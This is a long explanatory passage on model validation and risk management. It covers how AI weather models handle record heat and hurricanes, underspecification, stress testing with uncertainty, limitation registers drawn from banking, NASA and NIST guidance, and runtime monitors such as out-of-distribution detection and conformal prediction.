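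Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the comparison was unfair because its AI models give a single forecast, which their training pushes towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 70% chance of 36°C and a 30% chance of 41°C, and the local record is 39°C. The average is 37.5°C, which is below the record even if those odds are exactly right. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it can forecast 41°C.

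They therefore compared forecasts of heat over land in 2022 from *ensembles*, sets of about 50 forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. Two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, including on records. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. The physics ensemble's narrow spread explains much of that gap, since a standard statistical correction cut the ensemble's figure to between 9% and 16%. Even after that correction, the AI ensembles gave better probabilities for records.

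The answer also depends on what counts as the truth. Two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contain 795,818 and 622,799 heat records, and only 317,268 are in both. When the researchers scored the forecasts against the second reconstruction, most of the AI advantage disappeared, and the physics ensemble gave better probabilities for records three days ahead. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations favoured the AI models again. Even there, though, about half of the records were hotter than every forecast WeatherNext 2 or WeatherGen had made, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble. (Some of those misses may come from comparing a single station with the average over a grid cell.)

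Wessel and colleagues' comparison is correct and overturns the general claim that physics-based models forecast record heat better. But as they acknowledge, it doesn't show that the AI models extrapolate well. A model can outperform another on records and still do much worse on records than on ordinary days, and the second comparison is the one that matters for setting a limit. A local record may also be less novel than it sounds, because 40°C in London is new for London but not for a model trained on data from the whole world. According to Physics World, Zhang's team is now testing probabilistic models as well.

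### Why AI models still do so well in hurricane season

AI models forecast hurricanes very well in 2025 and 2026. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecast Verification Report* that, in the Atlantic in 2025, Google DeepMind's model was slightly more accurate than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts of storm tracks from 12 to 72 hours ahead. The official forecasts were more accurate than nearly all the others. Lowry (2026) reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that the lead grew in 2026, with DeepMind's track forecasts up to 6 September as much as 30% better than the official ones at five days. Meszaros (2026) reported in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that, in early October, conventional models first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly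 forecast the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

This is consistent with the experiment with the missing storms. A hurricane's path depends largely on large-scale winds that are not themselves rare, and Sun's model predicted the paths of Category 5 storms about as well when its training data included no strong tropical storms, but it couldn't predict their strength. The models in use today have also been trained on decades of strong storms, so most of a hurricane season, even one with three Category 5 storms like 2025, is probably inside their range.

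The recent evidence on intensity is more mixed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics ensemble on storms from 2025. FGN, the DeepMind model also known as WeatherNext 2, forecast location better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms that could be scored, but it underestimated peak winds, which the physics ensemble forecast more accurately. Lowry reports that DeepMind's intensity forecasts were as accurate as the official ones in 2026, but that ECMWF's own AI model was worse in 2025 than a simple forecast based on past averages. A correction introduced in August 2026 cut the ECMWF model's intensity error to a third of its previous level when its developers applied it to the 2025 storms, but they have not yet shown that it works as well on new storms.

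A single figure for "hurricane skill" would therefore hide differences in how well the evidence supports these models. A forecaster has good reason to trust them on a hurricane's path, somewhat less reason to trust them on its future strength, and little evidence either way about a storm stronger than any on record.

### Equal scores, different models

Training doesn't always settle which of several possible models comes out. Suppose a model scores pictures as

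score = a × (bear shape) + (1 − a) × (snow),

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. If every bear in the data stands on snow and no other animal does, every value of a gives exactly the same answers, in training and on a random held-out set. On a bear standing on grass, however, the score is a, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The data leave a undetermined, and something as arbitrary as the random numbers at the start of training may decide it. Researchers call this *underspecification*.

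D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) made the term "underspecification" familiar with *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained an image classifier 50 times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. The 50 versions had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pictures, but their accuracy varied far more on artificially pixelated ones. Versions of a model for diabetic eye disease also differed more in accuracy on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

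Chalumeau and colleagues found something similar in two weather models, GenCast and FourCastNet 3, trained on the same historical weather data. Their global average scores differed by only about 1%. GenCast scored 3% to 5% better near tropical cyclones, yet it underestimated peak winds more than FourCastNet 3 did for roughly the first six days. The models also differ in design, so chance in training can't fully explain these results. But a buyer who compared only the global scores would have missed the differences near cyclones.

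A practical check is to train several versions of a model with different random starting points and compare them on unusual inputs. If the versions disagree on an input, the training data have not determined the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is reliable, because versions with the same gap in their data can all fail on the same input. Sun and colleagues trained five versions on data without the strong storms, and none realistically reproduced a Category 5 storm. Zhang and colleagues found that even AI models with different designs tend to make errors on the same events.

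### Stress tests

In a stress test, the tester holds all but one condition fixed and makes that one steadily harder until performance is clearly unacceptable. Stopping at the edge of the planned range would show only that the limit lies somewhere beyond it. Using the same subjects at every step helps ensure that a drop in performance comes from the changed condition and not from a harder set of cases.

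The steps can be real or simulated. Darkening daytime pictures with software is easy and gives exact control, but it doesn't reproduce the noise and motion blur of a real camera at night. The National Academies call this kind of mismatch *sim-to-real shift* when a model is trained on simulated data, and simulated tests have the same problem. A sensible compromise is to search for the limit in simulation, then confirm it with fewer real cases on either side.

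For example, the model that looks for missing people in the rescue drone's camera images must find at least 90% of them to meet its specification. The testers fly the drone over grass in daylight, with volunteers in the open, and get these (invented) results.

| Height | People found | Sensitivity | 90% interval | Meets the 90% requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 metres | 196 of 200 | 98% | 95% to 99% | yes |
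| 40 metres | 190 of 200 | 95% | 92% to 97% | yes |
| 50 metres | 184 of 200 | 92% | 88% to 95% | not shown |
| 60 metres | 168 of 200 | 84% | 79% to 88% | no |

The data support a limit of 40 metres. Measured sensitivity at 50 metres is above 90%, but a model with a true sensitivity of 89% could easily have produced that result. The model's true sensitivity probably drops below 90% somewhere between 40 and 60 metres. If it is 92% at 50 metres, the team would need about 500 people at that height for even a 50% chance of showing that it exceeds 90%.

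A stress test that varies only one condition can't reveal failures caused by a combination of conditions, and separate limits in a written range have the same weakness. Repeating the test with the other conditions at their worst permitted values catches many of these failures, but not all. Stress tests also miss the effects of any condition that nobody thought to vary, so they don't replace a test at a new site.

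### Stating a limit with its uncertainty

A usable statement of the drone's limit includes the conditions, the requirement, the amount of evidence and the heights at which results are inconclusive. For example, it could read: "Over grass in daylight, with people in the open, the model finds at least 90% of people at heights up to 40 metres (200 people at each height, 95% confidence). Results at 50 metres are inconclusive. At 60 metres the model does not meet the requirement." Anyone who later enters the limit in a risk register should copy the whole statement, not just the 40-metre figure.

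The interval is honest only if the cases are independent. Suppose the 200 people at each height were really 10 volunteers whom the drone passed 20 times each. If m is the number of passes per volunteer and r is the correlation between passes of the same volunteer, the 200 cases are worth about

200 / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. With r = 0.5 that is 19. At 40 metres the lower end of the interval would fall from 92% to about 77%, and the team could no longer claim that the model meets the requirement there. The record-breaking weather raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Zhang and colleagues plot error against the size of the record with 95% bands, which is a good way to show a limit that sets in gradually. But a single heatwave can break records in many neighbouring grid cells, as they note, so the bands are probably too narrow.

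Results from several sites need a different interval again. At each of the four health systems that used the new sepsis model, the 95% interval for the AUC was only about 0.01 either way, because each had tens of thousands of visits. Those intervals describe the four systems and not the next one. The four AUCs have a mean of 0.87 and a standard deviation of 0.046, so a rough 95% range for a fifth system is

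0.87 ± 3.18 × 0.046 × √(1 + 1/4), or about 0.71 to 1.03.

The factor 3.18 is large because four sites are too few to give a good estimate of how much sites vary. Repeating the calculation on a scale that keeps the AUC from exceeding 1, its maximum, gives a range of 0.62 to 0.97. Both calculations treat the four health systems as a random sample of those that might use the model, which they aren't. Still, the model's performance at a new hospital could be anywhere from mediocre to excellent, which supports Wong and colleagues' advice that each health system should test it locally.

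### Choosing tests when outside data are scarce

When the testing budget is small, a reasonable rule is to test a few cases from many different settings before testing many cases from one, starting with the settings where a failure is plausible and would have serious consequences. The sepsis results varied far more between health systems than chance would produce within any one of them, so doubling the number of patients at the same four systems would have taught the researchers almost nothing about how the model would perform at a fifth.

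A few cases can be enough to detect a large drop in performance, though not to measure it. Suppose the sepsis alarm from the earlier example misses 10% of cases in adults, and the hospital can find only 20 past cases in children. It decides beforehand to treat children as outside the range if the alarm misses 6 or more. If the alarm works as well in children as in adults, there is about a 1% chance that it will miss that many. If it misses half the cases in children, the chance is about 98%. But if it misses 20%, twice the rate in adults, the chance is only about 20%. Passing this test therefore makes a very large drop unlikely but could easily hide a doubling of the miss rate, so the hospital would need many more cases before it could call the alarm validated for children.

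Developers who have no data from outside the validated range can hold back some of the data they have. They can train on all hospitals but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital, or they can remove the most extreme cases from the training data, as Sun and colleagues did. This requires no new data but can take a lot of computing time. Each FourCastNet model took about seven days to train on four processors, and the experiment needed 25 models. Removing only the extremes that matter most for the intended use takes less computing time.

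Outside cases, like other test data, are for the final check. If the alarm fails on the 20 children and the developers adjust it until it passes, those 20 cases have become training data, and the hospital has to find new ones.

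## How to manage a model's limitations as risks

A *limitation* is a stated condition under which tests show that a model performs poorly, or under which it has not been tested. Documenting a limitation does not by itself prevent people from using the model under that condition. For example, the manual for a model that reads hospital scans might state that the model has not been tested on children. If a radiographer scans a child without checking the manual, the model will still read the scan like any other.

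The sentence on page 41 protects children only after someone has rated the risk, put a control in place, named an owner and set a review date. A *limitation register* lists these details for every limitation. The rating determines how much effort a limitation deserves. The control changes what happens to the child's scan, and the owner has to act if the control fails. The review date matters because a hospital that scans ten children a year may scan a thousand after it opens a children's ward.

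### The US banking guidance

US bank regulators have long treated models as a source of risk. Their general guidance from April 2011, SR 11-7, stayed in force until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same text.

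The agencies treat a model's overall risk as depending on its *inherent risk* and its *materiality*. Inherent risk comes from the model itself, including its assumptions, complexity, input quality and any data constraints. Materiality depends on *exposure* and *purpose*. Exposure is how much the output matters to the bank's decisions, and a bank can measure it by the size of a loan portfolio, for example. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and models that help meet regulatory requirements generally count as riskier than those that don't. If one bank uses a model on $50 million of loans and another uses the same model on $5 billion, the inherent risk is the same but the second bank's exposure is a hundred times larger.

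Exposure to a limitation also varies between hospitals. Epic's second sepsis model can't give a reliable score without an early blood count, and the share of sepsis cases lacking one was about three times as large at Michigan as at Emory. So each user has to rate the risk from a limitation, even if the supplier has listed it.

According to the Federal Reserve and its partners, "even a fundamentally sound model producing accurate outputs" can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. An organisation that rated its models on accuracy alone would have found no problem with the cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

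Banks generally validate a model before they first use it, but an urgent business need may lead them to start earlier. In that case, the agencies advise paying more attention to the model's limitations, telling the relevant people about them, and choosing controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The agencies don't forbid extending a model beyond its original purpose, but a bank that does so should consider analyzing the new use further and review whether its existing controls can manage the added risk. By the agencies' standard, a hospital that runs the scan reader on children is using a model before validation, regardless of its results in adults.

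The guidance also calls for *effective challenge*, which is critical analysis by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change. Standing is easy to overlook. A junior analyst may correctly object that a rating is too low, but the challenge is not effective if nobody has to answer the objection.

An organisation outside banking has to change the definition of model risk before it adopts this scheme. SR 26-2 defines it as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so a missed diagnosis would count only if it cost the hospital money.

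The guidance isn't enforceable. The agencies write that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although they may still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), objected that bankers now have to sort out for themselves many of the concerns about these systems.

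Regulators have since filled part of this gap. In autumn 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic systems, which it calls "Super Intelligence". The framework bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure rather than on technical sophistication, so a simple agent that can initiate transactions may need more control than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. In September, the umbrella group for the state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published its own questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

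### NASA's standard

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024) is the current version of the standard that followed the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Its 43 requirements are binding only on projects whose directives or contracts cite them, but NASA highly recommends them for critical decisions.

The standard distinguishes several boundaries that are easy to confuse. A model's *limits* are the widest boundary, beyond which it does not function correctly. Its *domain of validation* covers the inputs for which its results compare well with reality or an accepted substitute. Its *permissible uses* are the purposes for which the organisation formally allows it. A handbook for applying the standard, approved in February (NASA, 2026), also defines *limits of operation*, beyond which the accuracy, precision and uncertainty of the results are "indeterminate". Between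 the limits of operation and the wider limits, a model still produces plausible numbers, as Crater did.

Before using a model, a team must compare the proposed use with the permissible ones and record whether the model is appropriate. If the team goes ahead outside the permissible uses or the domain of validation, NASA requires it to attach a warning, called a placard, to the model and the results. The placard must state what type of limit was exceeded, by how much, and the likely consequences for the results. For the foam that hit Columbia, the placard would have had to state that the foam's volume was 400 times the tested maximum.

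People who report results to decision makers must also warn them of any violated assumption or limit and estimate its effect, at least qualitatively. They must describe the uncertainty in numbers or words, or state clearly that no estimate is available. That statement is useful because readers can easily take a missing error bar to mean a small error.

The 2024 version split the single assessment into two. Developers complete the *capability assessment*, which covers the data, verification, validation, technical review and management of the development process, by the time they release a model. Users carry out the *results assessment* after they have run the model. It covers whether the use was appropriate, where the inputs came from, how uncertain the results are and how much they change when the inputs change slightly, as well as review and management. The scan reader could score very well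 on capability because it was thoroughly tested on adults, while its result for a nine-year-old scores very badly on whether the use was appropriate. Averaging the two scores would hide the problem. NASA suggests grading each factor from 0 to 4 and advises against combining the grades. It sets no minimum grade, so each project chooses its own thresholds and reports where it falls short.

Teams must also record every defect from discovery to closure and report the risks of relying on the results, together with the reasons for accepting them. Both requirements resemble parts of a register.

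According to the NASA handbook, teams should apply the standard to AI models that predict how a real system will respond, in much the same way as to other models. The standard mostly doesn't cover chatbots and note-takers that only support the work. The handbook also warns that *surrogate models*, which are fast approximations trained on a slower model's outputs, take on all of that model's assumptions and limitations and add their own. A surrogate's register should therefore start with a copy of the original model's entries.

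### NIST and the Bank of England

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary and meant for organisations of any kind. Its four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The guidance under Manage comes closest to describing a risk register. Organisations following it rank risks by impact, likelihood and available resources, then mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each high-priority risk. They document the risk that remains, called *residual risk*, and tell buyers and users about known limitations.

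That last step is NIST's most useful addition. SR 26-2 and the NASA standard mostly concern what happens inside the organisation that relies on a model, but a warning about children is likely to get lost between the supplier and the hospital. NIST is revising the framework because a White House plan of July 2025 told it to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. The guidance on managing risks, which still lists SR 11-7 as a reference, will change after the framework does.

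The Bank of England's *SS1/23* (2023) has been in effect since May 2024 and applies to firms permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its five principles cover the identification and classification of models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and mitigants for model risk. They apply "regardless of technology", whereas SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI. The Bank also expects each firm to make an appropriate senior manager responsible for the whole framework, so the owners of individual limitations have somebody to report to. Since April 2026, the Bank of England's *LIAF01/26* (2026) has also required these firms to assess their management of stress-test models against the principles.

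### Building a register entry

Suppose a hospital uses the scan reader to look for a disease, and no doctor reads the scans that the model clears. A finished register entry for children, with invented numbers, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | Patient under 18; the test data include nobody under 18 |
| Consequence | The model clears a child who has the disease, and treatment starts months late |
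| Exposure | 1,000 scans a year, about 3% of them from children with the disease |
| Severity | Catastrophic, with the model as the only reader: red |
| Evidence | None in children; miss rate taken as 5% to 40%, so 1.5 to 12 missed cases a year |
| Control | Software withholds these scans from the model, and a radiologist reads them the same day |
| Owner | The head of radiology, by name |
| Review | 1 June 2027, or sooner after any event on the trigger list |

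**Condition.** A person or software must be able to check whether the condition holds. "Under 18" can be checked, but "atypical patients" is too vague. The entry should also distinguish untested conditions from those in which the model is known to fail, because more data may remove the first kind of limitation but will only confirm the second.

The consequence entry should trace the error to its effect on a person, in this case a child whose treatment starts months late, rather than stop at "reduced accuracy."

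The hospital should measure exposure by how the model is actually used. The supplier may intend the model for adults only, but the hospital's records show 1,000 scans of children. At a prevalence of 3%, about 30 of those scans come from children with the disease.

Many risk registers multiply a score for severity by a score for likelihood, but nobody knows the likelihood when a model is used outside its validated range. NASA offers a grid that instead combines the worst consequence of a wrong decision with the model's influence on that decision.

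| Influence of the model | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling (no other information) | green | yellow | red | red | red |
| Significant | green | yellow | yellow | red | red |
| Moderate | green | yellow | yellow | yellow | red |
| Minor | green | green | green | yellow | yellow |
| Negligible | green | green | green | green | yellow |

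NASA uses the colours to decide how strictly a project should follow the standard, but a hospital could use them to decide which limitations need a control before anyone uses the model again. Death or permanent disability counts as catastrophic, and the scan reader's influence is controlling because it is the only reader, so the entry is red. If a radiologist read every scan and the model provided only limited support, its influence would be minor and the entry would be yellow.

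If 30 children a year have the disease, a miss rate of 5% means 1.5 missed cases a year and a miss rate of 40% means 12. The entry should state the evidence for these rates. The lower rate, 5%, is the miss rate in adults, and using it assumes that the model does no better in children. The upper rate, 40%, is the radiologists' judgement, which may be too optimistic. In the review by Laborie and colleagues, adult-trained models missed 32% to 74% of lung nodules in children. If the scan reader looked for lung nodules, the upper figure should be about 22 missed cases, not 12.

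**Control.** Suppose the age check blocks 95% of the children's scans. The other 50, perhaps those with a missing or wrong date of birth, still reach the model. On average, 1.5 of these 50 children have the disease, and the model misses 0.075 to 0.6 cases.

The remaining risk should include cases missed among the 950 blocked scans, as well as the 0.075 to 0.6 missed among the scans that get through. The blocked scans include 28.5 diseased children, and somebody still has to read them. If the radiologist misses 10% of these cases, that adds 2.85 missed cases, for a total of about 2.9 to 3.5 a year. If nobody reads the blocked scans, the control has made things much worse.

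The children whose scans get past the check may also be more likely than others to be ill, because a child who arrives unconscious by ambulance is more likely to have no date of birth on record. If 10% of those 50 children had the disease instead of 3%, the model would miss 0.25 to 2 cases on average.

The risk's owner should be one person with the authority to stop the model from reading children's scans. The developer is a poor choice because a limitation reflects badly on their work. Someone other than the owner should challenge the risk rating.

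Each entry needs review triggers as well as a review date, since the facts behind it can change the week after a review. Sensible triggers for the scan reader are a new version of the model, a change to the software that records dates of birth, a missed case in a child, and a large rise in the number of children scanned. The Federal Reserve and its partners similarly recommend that even for models a bank considers immaterial, it monitor the conditions under which they could become material. A proposal to start using the scan reader on children should go through a formal change procedure.

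### Choosing a treatment

The hospital could narrow the model's use, add a second check, gather data or accept the risk. The figures below are based on the assumption that the radiologist misses 10% of cases and takes ten minutes per scan.

| Treatment | Missed cases a year | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the risk | 1.5 to 12 | Borne by the children |
| Narrow the use: the radiologist reads the blocked scans alone | 2.9 to 3.5 | About 160 hours of reading |
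| Add a check: the radiologist and the model both read the same scans | 0.2 to 3.5 | The same hours, plus false alarms |
| Gather data, with no control in the meantime | 1.5 to 12 until the results are in | Finding past scans with known diagnoses |

Narrowing the use isn't certain to help. If the model misses a share m of cases and the radiologist misses a share h, the number of missed cases that the age check prevents each year is

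28.5 × (m − h).

If h is 10%, the check prevents about 8.6 missed cases when the model misses 40% of cases, but causes 1.4 extra ones when the model misses 5%. The possible gain is much larger than the possible loss, so blocking the scans is the better choice unless the hospital has good reason to believe that the model misses fewer than 10%.

In theory, having both the radiologist and the model read the scans is even better, because a diseased child goes undetected only if both miss the disease. The range for their combined miss rate is wide because it depends on whether they miss the same cases. At the lower end their errors are independent, and at the upper end the model misses every case the radiologist misses. In practice, a radiologist who has seen that the model cleared a scan may look less carefully. The hospital can reduce this effect by having the radiologist record a finding before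 seeing the model's. The hospital would also have to follow up the model's false alarms, and neither the false alarm rate nor the miss rate in children is known.

The hospital can gather data without putting any child at risk by running the model on old scans whose diagnoses it knows. But a year of records contains only about 30 children with the disease. If the model missed 3 of them, the 95% interval for its miss rate would be about 2% to 27%, which is not much narrower than the original guess. Three years of records with 9 misses out of 90 would narrow the interval to about 5% to 18%. The hospital therefore needs a control in the meantime, and the best plan is probably to block the scans now, run the test, and reopen the entry when the results arrive.

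Accepting the risk can be reasonable when exposure is low. If the hospital scanned ten children a year, the expected number of missed cases would be 0.015 to 0.12 a year, or one every 8 to 67 years. Even then, someone with the authority to accept the risk should sign the entry and give a reason.

NIST also lists transferring a risk as an option, and suggests reviewing insurance policies, warranties and contracts to do so. Insurance can pay for the consequences of a missed diagnosis but doesn't prevent one. Sending the children's scans to a specialist hospital would transfer the work of reading them as well as the risk.

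### Limitations that several models share

A register with one entry per limitation can make the total risk look smaller than it is. Suppose a hospital accepts any limitation expected to cause no more than two missed cases a year. Five such limitations could cause ten missed cases a year, a total that nobody agreed to accept. The expected numbers add up whether or not the limitations are related, as long as no case is counted twice.

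Related limitations also make models less reliable as backups for each other. Suppose a sick child goes undetected only if the scan reader, a triage score and a discharge check all miss the illness, and each misses 20% of sick children. If their errors are independent, all three miss 0.2³ = 0.8% of sick children. But if the developers trained all three on the same adult patients, they may miss the same children, and the share could be as high as 20%. Zhang and colleagues found that AI weather models with different designs tend to make errors on the same events, which suggests that buying from different suppliers doesn't guarantee independent errors.

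Controls can also share a weakness. If each of the three models has an age check that reads the same date-of-birth field, one fault in that field disables all three checks.

For this reason, the Federal Reserve and its partners recommend assessing model risk in aggregate as well as model by model, with attention to shared data, assumptions and methods. The OCC framework for generative and agentic AI doesn't require banks to aggregate the risk from those systems. This seems like a weakness, because many banks probably build their systems on the same few language models. A simple remedy is to add a column to the risk register for the underlying cause and sort by it occasionally. Entries marked "no training data under 18" or "depends on the date-of-birth field" will appear together, and someone can rate them as a group.

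### Objections to limitation registers

A register can't list the limitations that nobody has thought of, which are the most dangerous, and a long register may make people believe that it is complete. An organisation can partly address this by allowing only uses inside the validated operating range and treating everything else as an open limitation, instead of allowing every use that the register doesn't restrict. The register then needs a general entry for conditions that nobody has described, with its own owner and controls, such as software that detects unfamiliar inputs and an easy way for staff to report odd results. NASA recommends that kind of reporting route from users to developers. Only further testing can reveal hidden limitations inside the validated range. For example, these measures would not have revealed that a melanoma model was relying on rulers in the photographs, because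 photographs with rulers were inside its range.

Ratings made without data are still worth writing down, despite the objection that they are guesses and that a table of numbers makes them look like measurements. The scan reader's range of 5% to 40% is partly a guess, but the hospital can't avoid guessing. If it lets the model read children's scans without a rating, it is in effect guessing that the risk is acceptable. A written range can be checked and corrected, as this one was through the comparison with lung nodules. The hospital can also use the range to see whether its decision depends on the unknown figure. If the radiologist missed 20% of cases instead of 10%, the age check could prevent up to 5.7 missed cases a year or cause up to 4.3 extra ones. The range would then no longer clearly favor one choice, and the hospital would urgently need data.

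The objection applies more strongly to scores. A rare fatal error might get 2 for likelihood and 5 for severity, while a frequent nuisance gets 5 and 2. Both products are 10, though hardly anyone would consider the two risks equal. The scores only rank likelihood and severity, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. If an organisation can estimate how many people would be harmed, it should use that estimate. Otherwise, a grid like NASA's at least shows likelihood and severity separately.

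The third complaint, that registers turn into paperwork, comes from experience with compliance work in general. US regulators seem to have some sympathy with it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2, repeats an earlier clarification that the OCC does not require community banks to validate their models every year. For models that banks judge immaterial, SR 26-2 itself calls for little more than identifying and monitoring them. A register can follow the same principle, with full entries for red and yellow limitations and a single line for each green one.

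There is little direct evidence on whether registers reduce harm. The NASA handbook supports its worksheet by citing research that linked surgical checklists to fewer deaths and complications. But a surgical team uses its checklist in the operating theatre, when it can still prevent an error, while people may open a register only once a quarter. The surgical evidence therefore supports the age check, which runs on every scan, more than the register entry that describes it. The case for the entry is that, without it, nobody would have a reason to install the check or to notice when it stopped working.

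### Signs that a register is not working

The most informative test is to compare the register with incident reports. If most incidents happened under conditions the register doesn't list, the organisation isn't looking hard enough for limitations. If most happened under listed conditions, the controls are failing.

In the controls column, "train users" and "see manual" are weak entries because they depend on someone remembering the limitation at the right moment. A technical control should leave a record that the owner can check. For example, the scan reader's age check should block about 18 children's scans a week. If it blocks none in a week, either no children were scanned or, more likely, the check is broken.

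Other signs are visible in the register itself. Nearly every rating is "medium". Review dates have passed, or someone has postponed them without changing anything else. The owner of an entry is a committee or someone who has left the organisation. Nobody has closed an entry since the model's release, although the developers have issued four new versions. If nobody can remember an entry leading someone to restrict or refuse a use of a model, the register probably has no effect on how people use the models.

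## How to detect out-of-range inputs while the model runs

A register entry protects people only if something detects when the listed condition arises. A *runtime monitor* is a component that checks during operation whether a model is still inside its validated range. The age check on the hospital's scan reader is a very simple runtime monitor that compares a date of birth with a limit. This kind of check can't detect a scan that looks unlike anything in the training data, because no field in the record records that.

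### Three kinds of monitor

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors by what they check.

- A *conditions monitor* compares sensor readings with the written operating conditions, such as a limit on altitude. (They call it an ODD monitor.)
- An *input monitor* checks whether an input resembles the training data, without using the model. (Their term is out-of-distribution monitor.)
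- A *model monitor* looks for signs in the model's output or internal values that it is likely to be wrong. (Their term is out-of-model-scope monitor.)

They tried all three on software that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. They trained a small detection model on synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as an error if the model missed the runway, outlined it too inaccurately or marked something else as a runway.

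The conditions monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles against a permitted approach path. The input monitor measured four simple properties of each image, including brightness and colour saturation, and rejected images with extreme values. The model monitor rejected a detection when the model's internal values fell outside the ranges recorded for correct detections in training. The first two columns of figures are shares of all test images, and the last column is calculated from them.

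| Monitors in use | Wrong and accepted | Right but rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Conditions | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Input | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together caught nearly half of the errors, but they rejected 40.8% of all images (last column). Rejecting the same share at random would have cut the accepted errors to 12.0%, not much worse than the monitors' 10.5%. The model monitor was the most selective, since 38% of the images it rejected were errors, compared with about 22% for each of the others.

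The input monitor did better when Dario and colleagues damaged the images on purpose. The model was wrong on 81.6% of images under the heaviest noise. The input monitor rejected all the images at that level, while the model monitor caught hardly any of the errors. But the input monitor also rejected about 79% of the images the model got right under medium fog, and it missed most of the errors under a medium frosted-glass blur. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these still reject too many good images to be used in safety-critical systems.

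Conditions monitors are the easiest to justify to a regulator, because anyone can read and check the rule. According to Torens and Gupta, aviation certification guidance requires supervision of environmental conditions during operation. A monitor can also give a graded score instead of a yes or no. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a self-parking car that combines readings of light, rain, fog and speed with the model's own uncertainty into a single confidence score, and recalculates it as conditions change.

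### How the main detectors work

Researchers have published dozens of *out-of-distribution detectors*. Most are model monitors in the scheme above, because they use the model's output or internal values. Each computes a score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

The simplest detector uses the model's confidence. A classifier first calculates a raw score z for each label, then turns the scores into probabilities:

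p(label k) = exp(z_k) / (sum of exp(z) over all labels).

Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 94%, while scores of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 give a top probability of 40%. The developers pick a threshold that the top probability exceeds in, say, 95% of familiar cases, and the detector flags any input that falls below it. This takes almost no extra compute, but it fails whenever the model is confidently wrong, as when the digit classifier is given an image of a shoe.

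Another family measures distance inside the network. Just before its final step, a network represents each input as a list of numbers called *features*. The developers run the training data through the network and record the average features of each class, μ, and how the features vary around the averages, Σ. For a new input with features f, the *Mahalanobis distance* to a class is given by

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ),

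and the detector uses the distance to the nearest class. The matrix Σ⁻¹ scales each direction by how much the training data vary in it. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and an unrelated one has a standard deviation of 10, a move of 5 units adds 25 to d² along the first but only 0.25 along the second. The leverage rule that chemists use for their applicability domains rests on the same idea.

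A third approach uses the earlier check for underspecification as a detector. Several versions of the model run side by side, and the system flags any input on which they disagree. Suppose one version gives a 100% probability that a picture shows a cat, and another gives a 100% probability that it shows a dog. Their average is 50% for each label, which suggests the same uncertainty as two versions that both rate the picture as ambiguous, at 50% for each label. But only the disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. The average confidence hides this difference, and detecting it requires running several models. As with the weather models, versions that share a gap can agree and still be wrong.

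### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* produces a set of labels instead of one and guarantees that the set contains the correct label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The basic version has four steps.

1. Hold back some cases with known answers, say 99, that played no part in training.
2. For each case, calculate how badly the model did, for example as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct label.
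3. Sort these 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new input, output every label whose score is at most 0.7, which here means every label with a probability of at least 30%.

The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, though a poor model produces larger sets.

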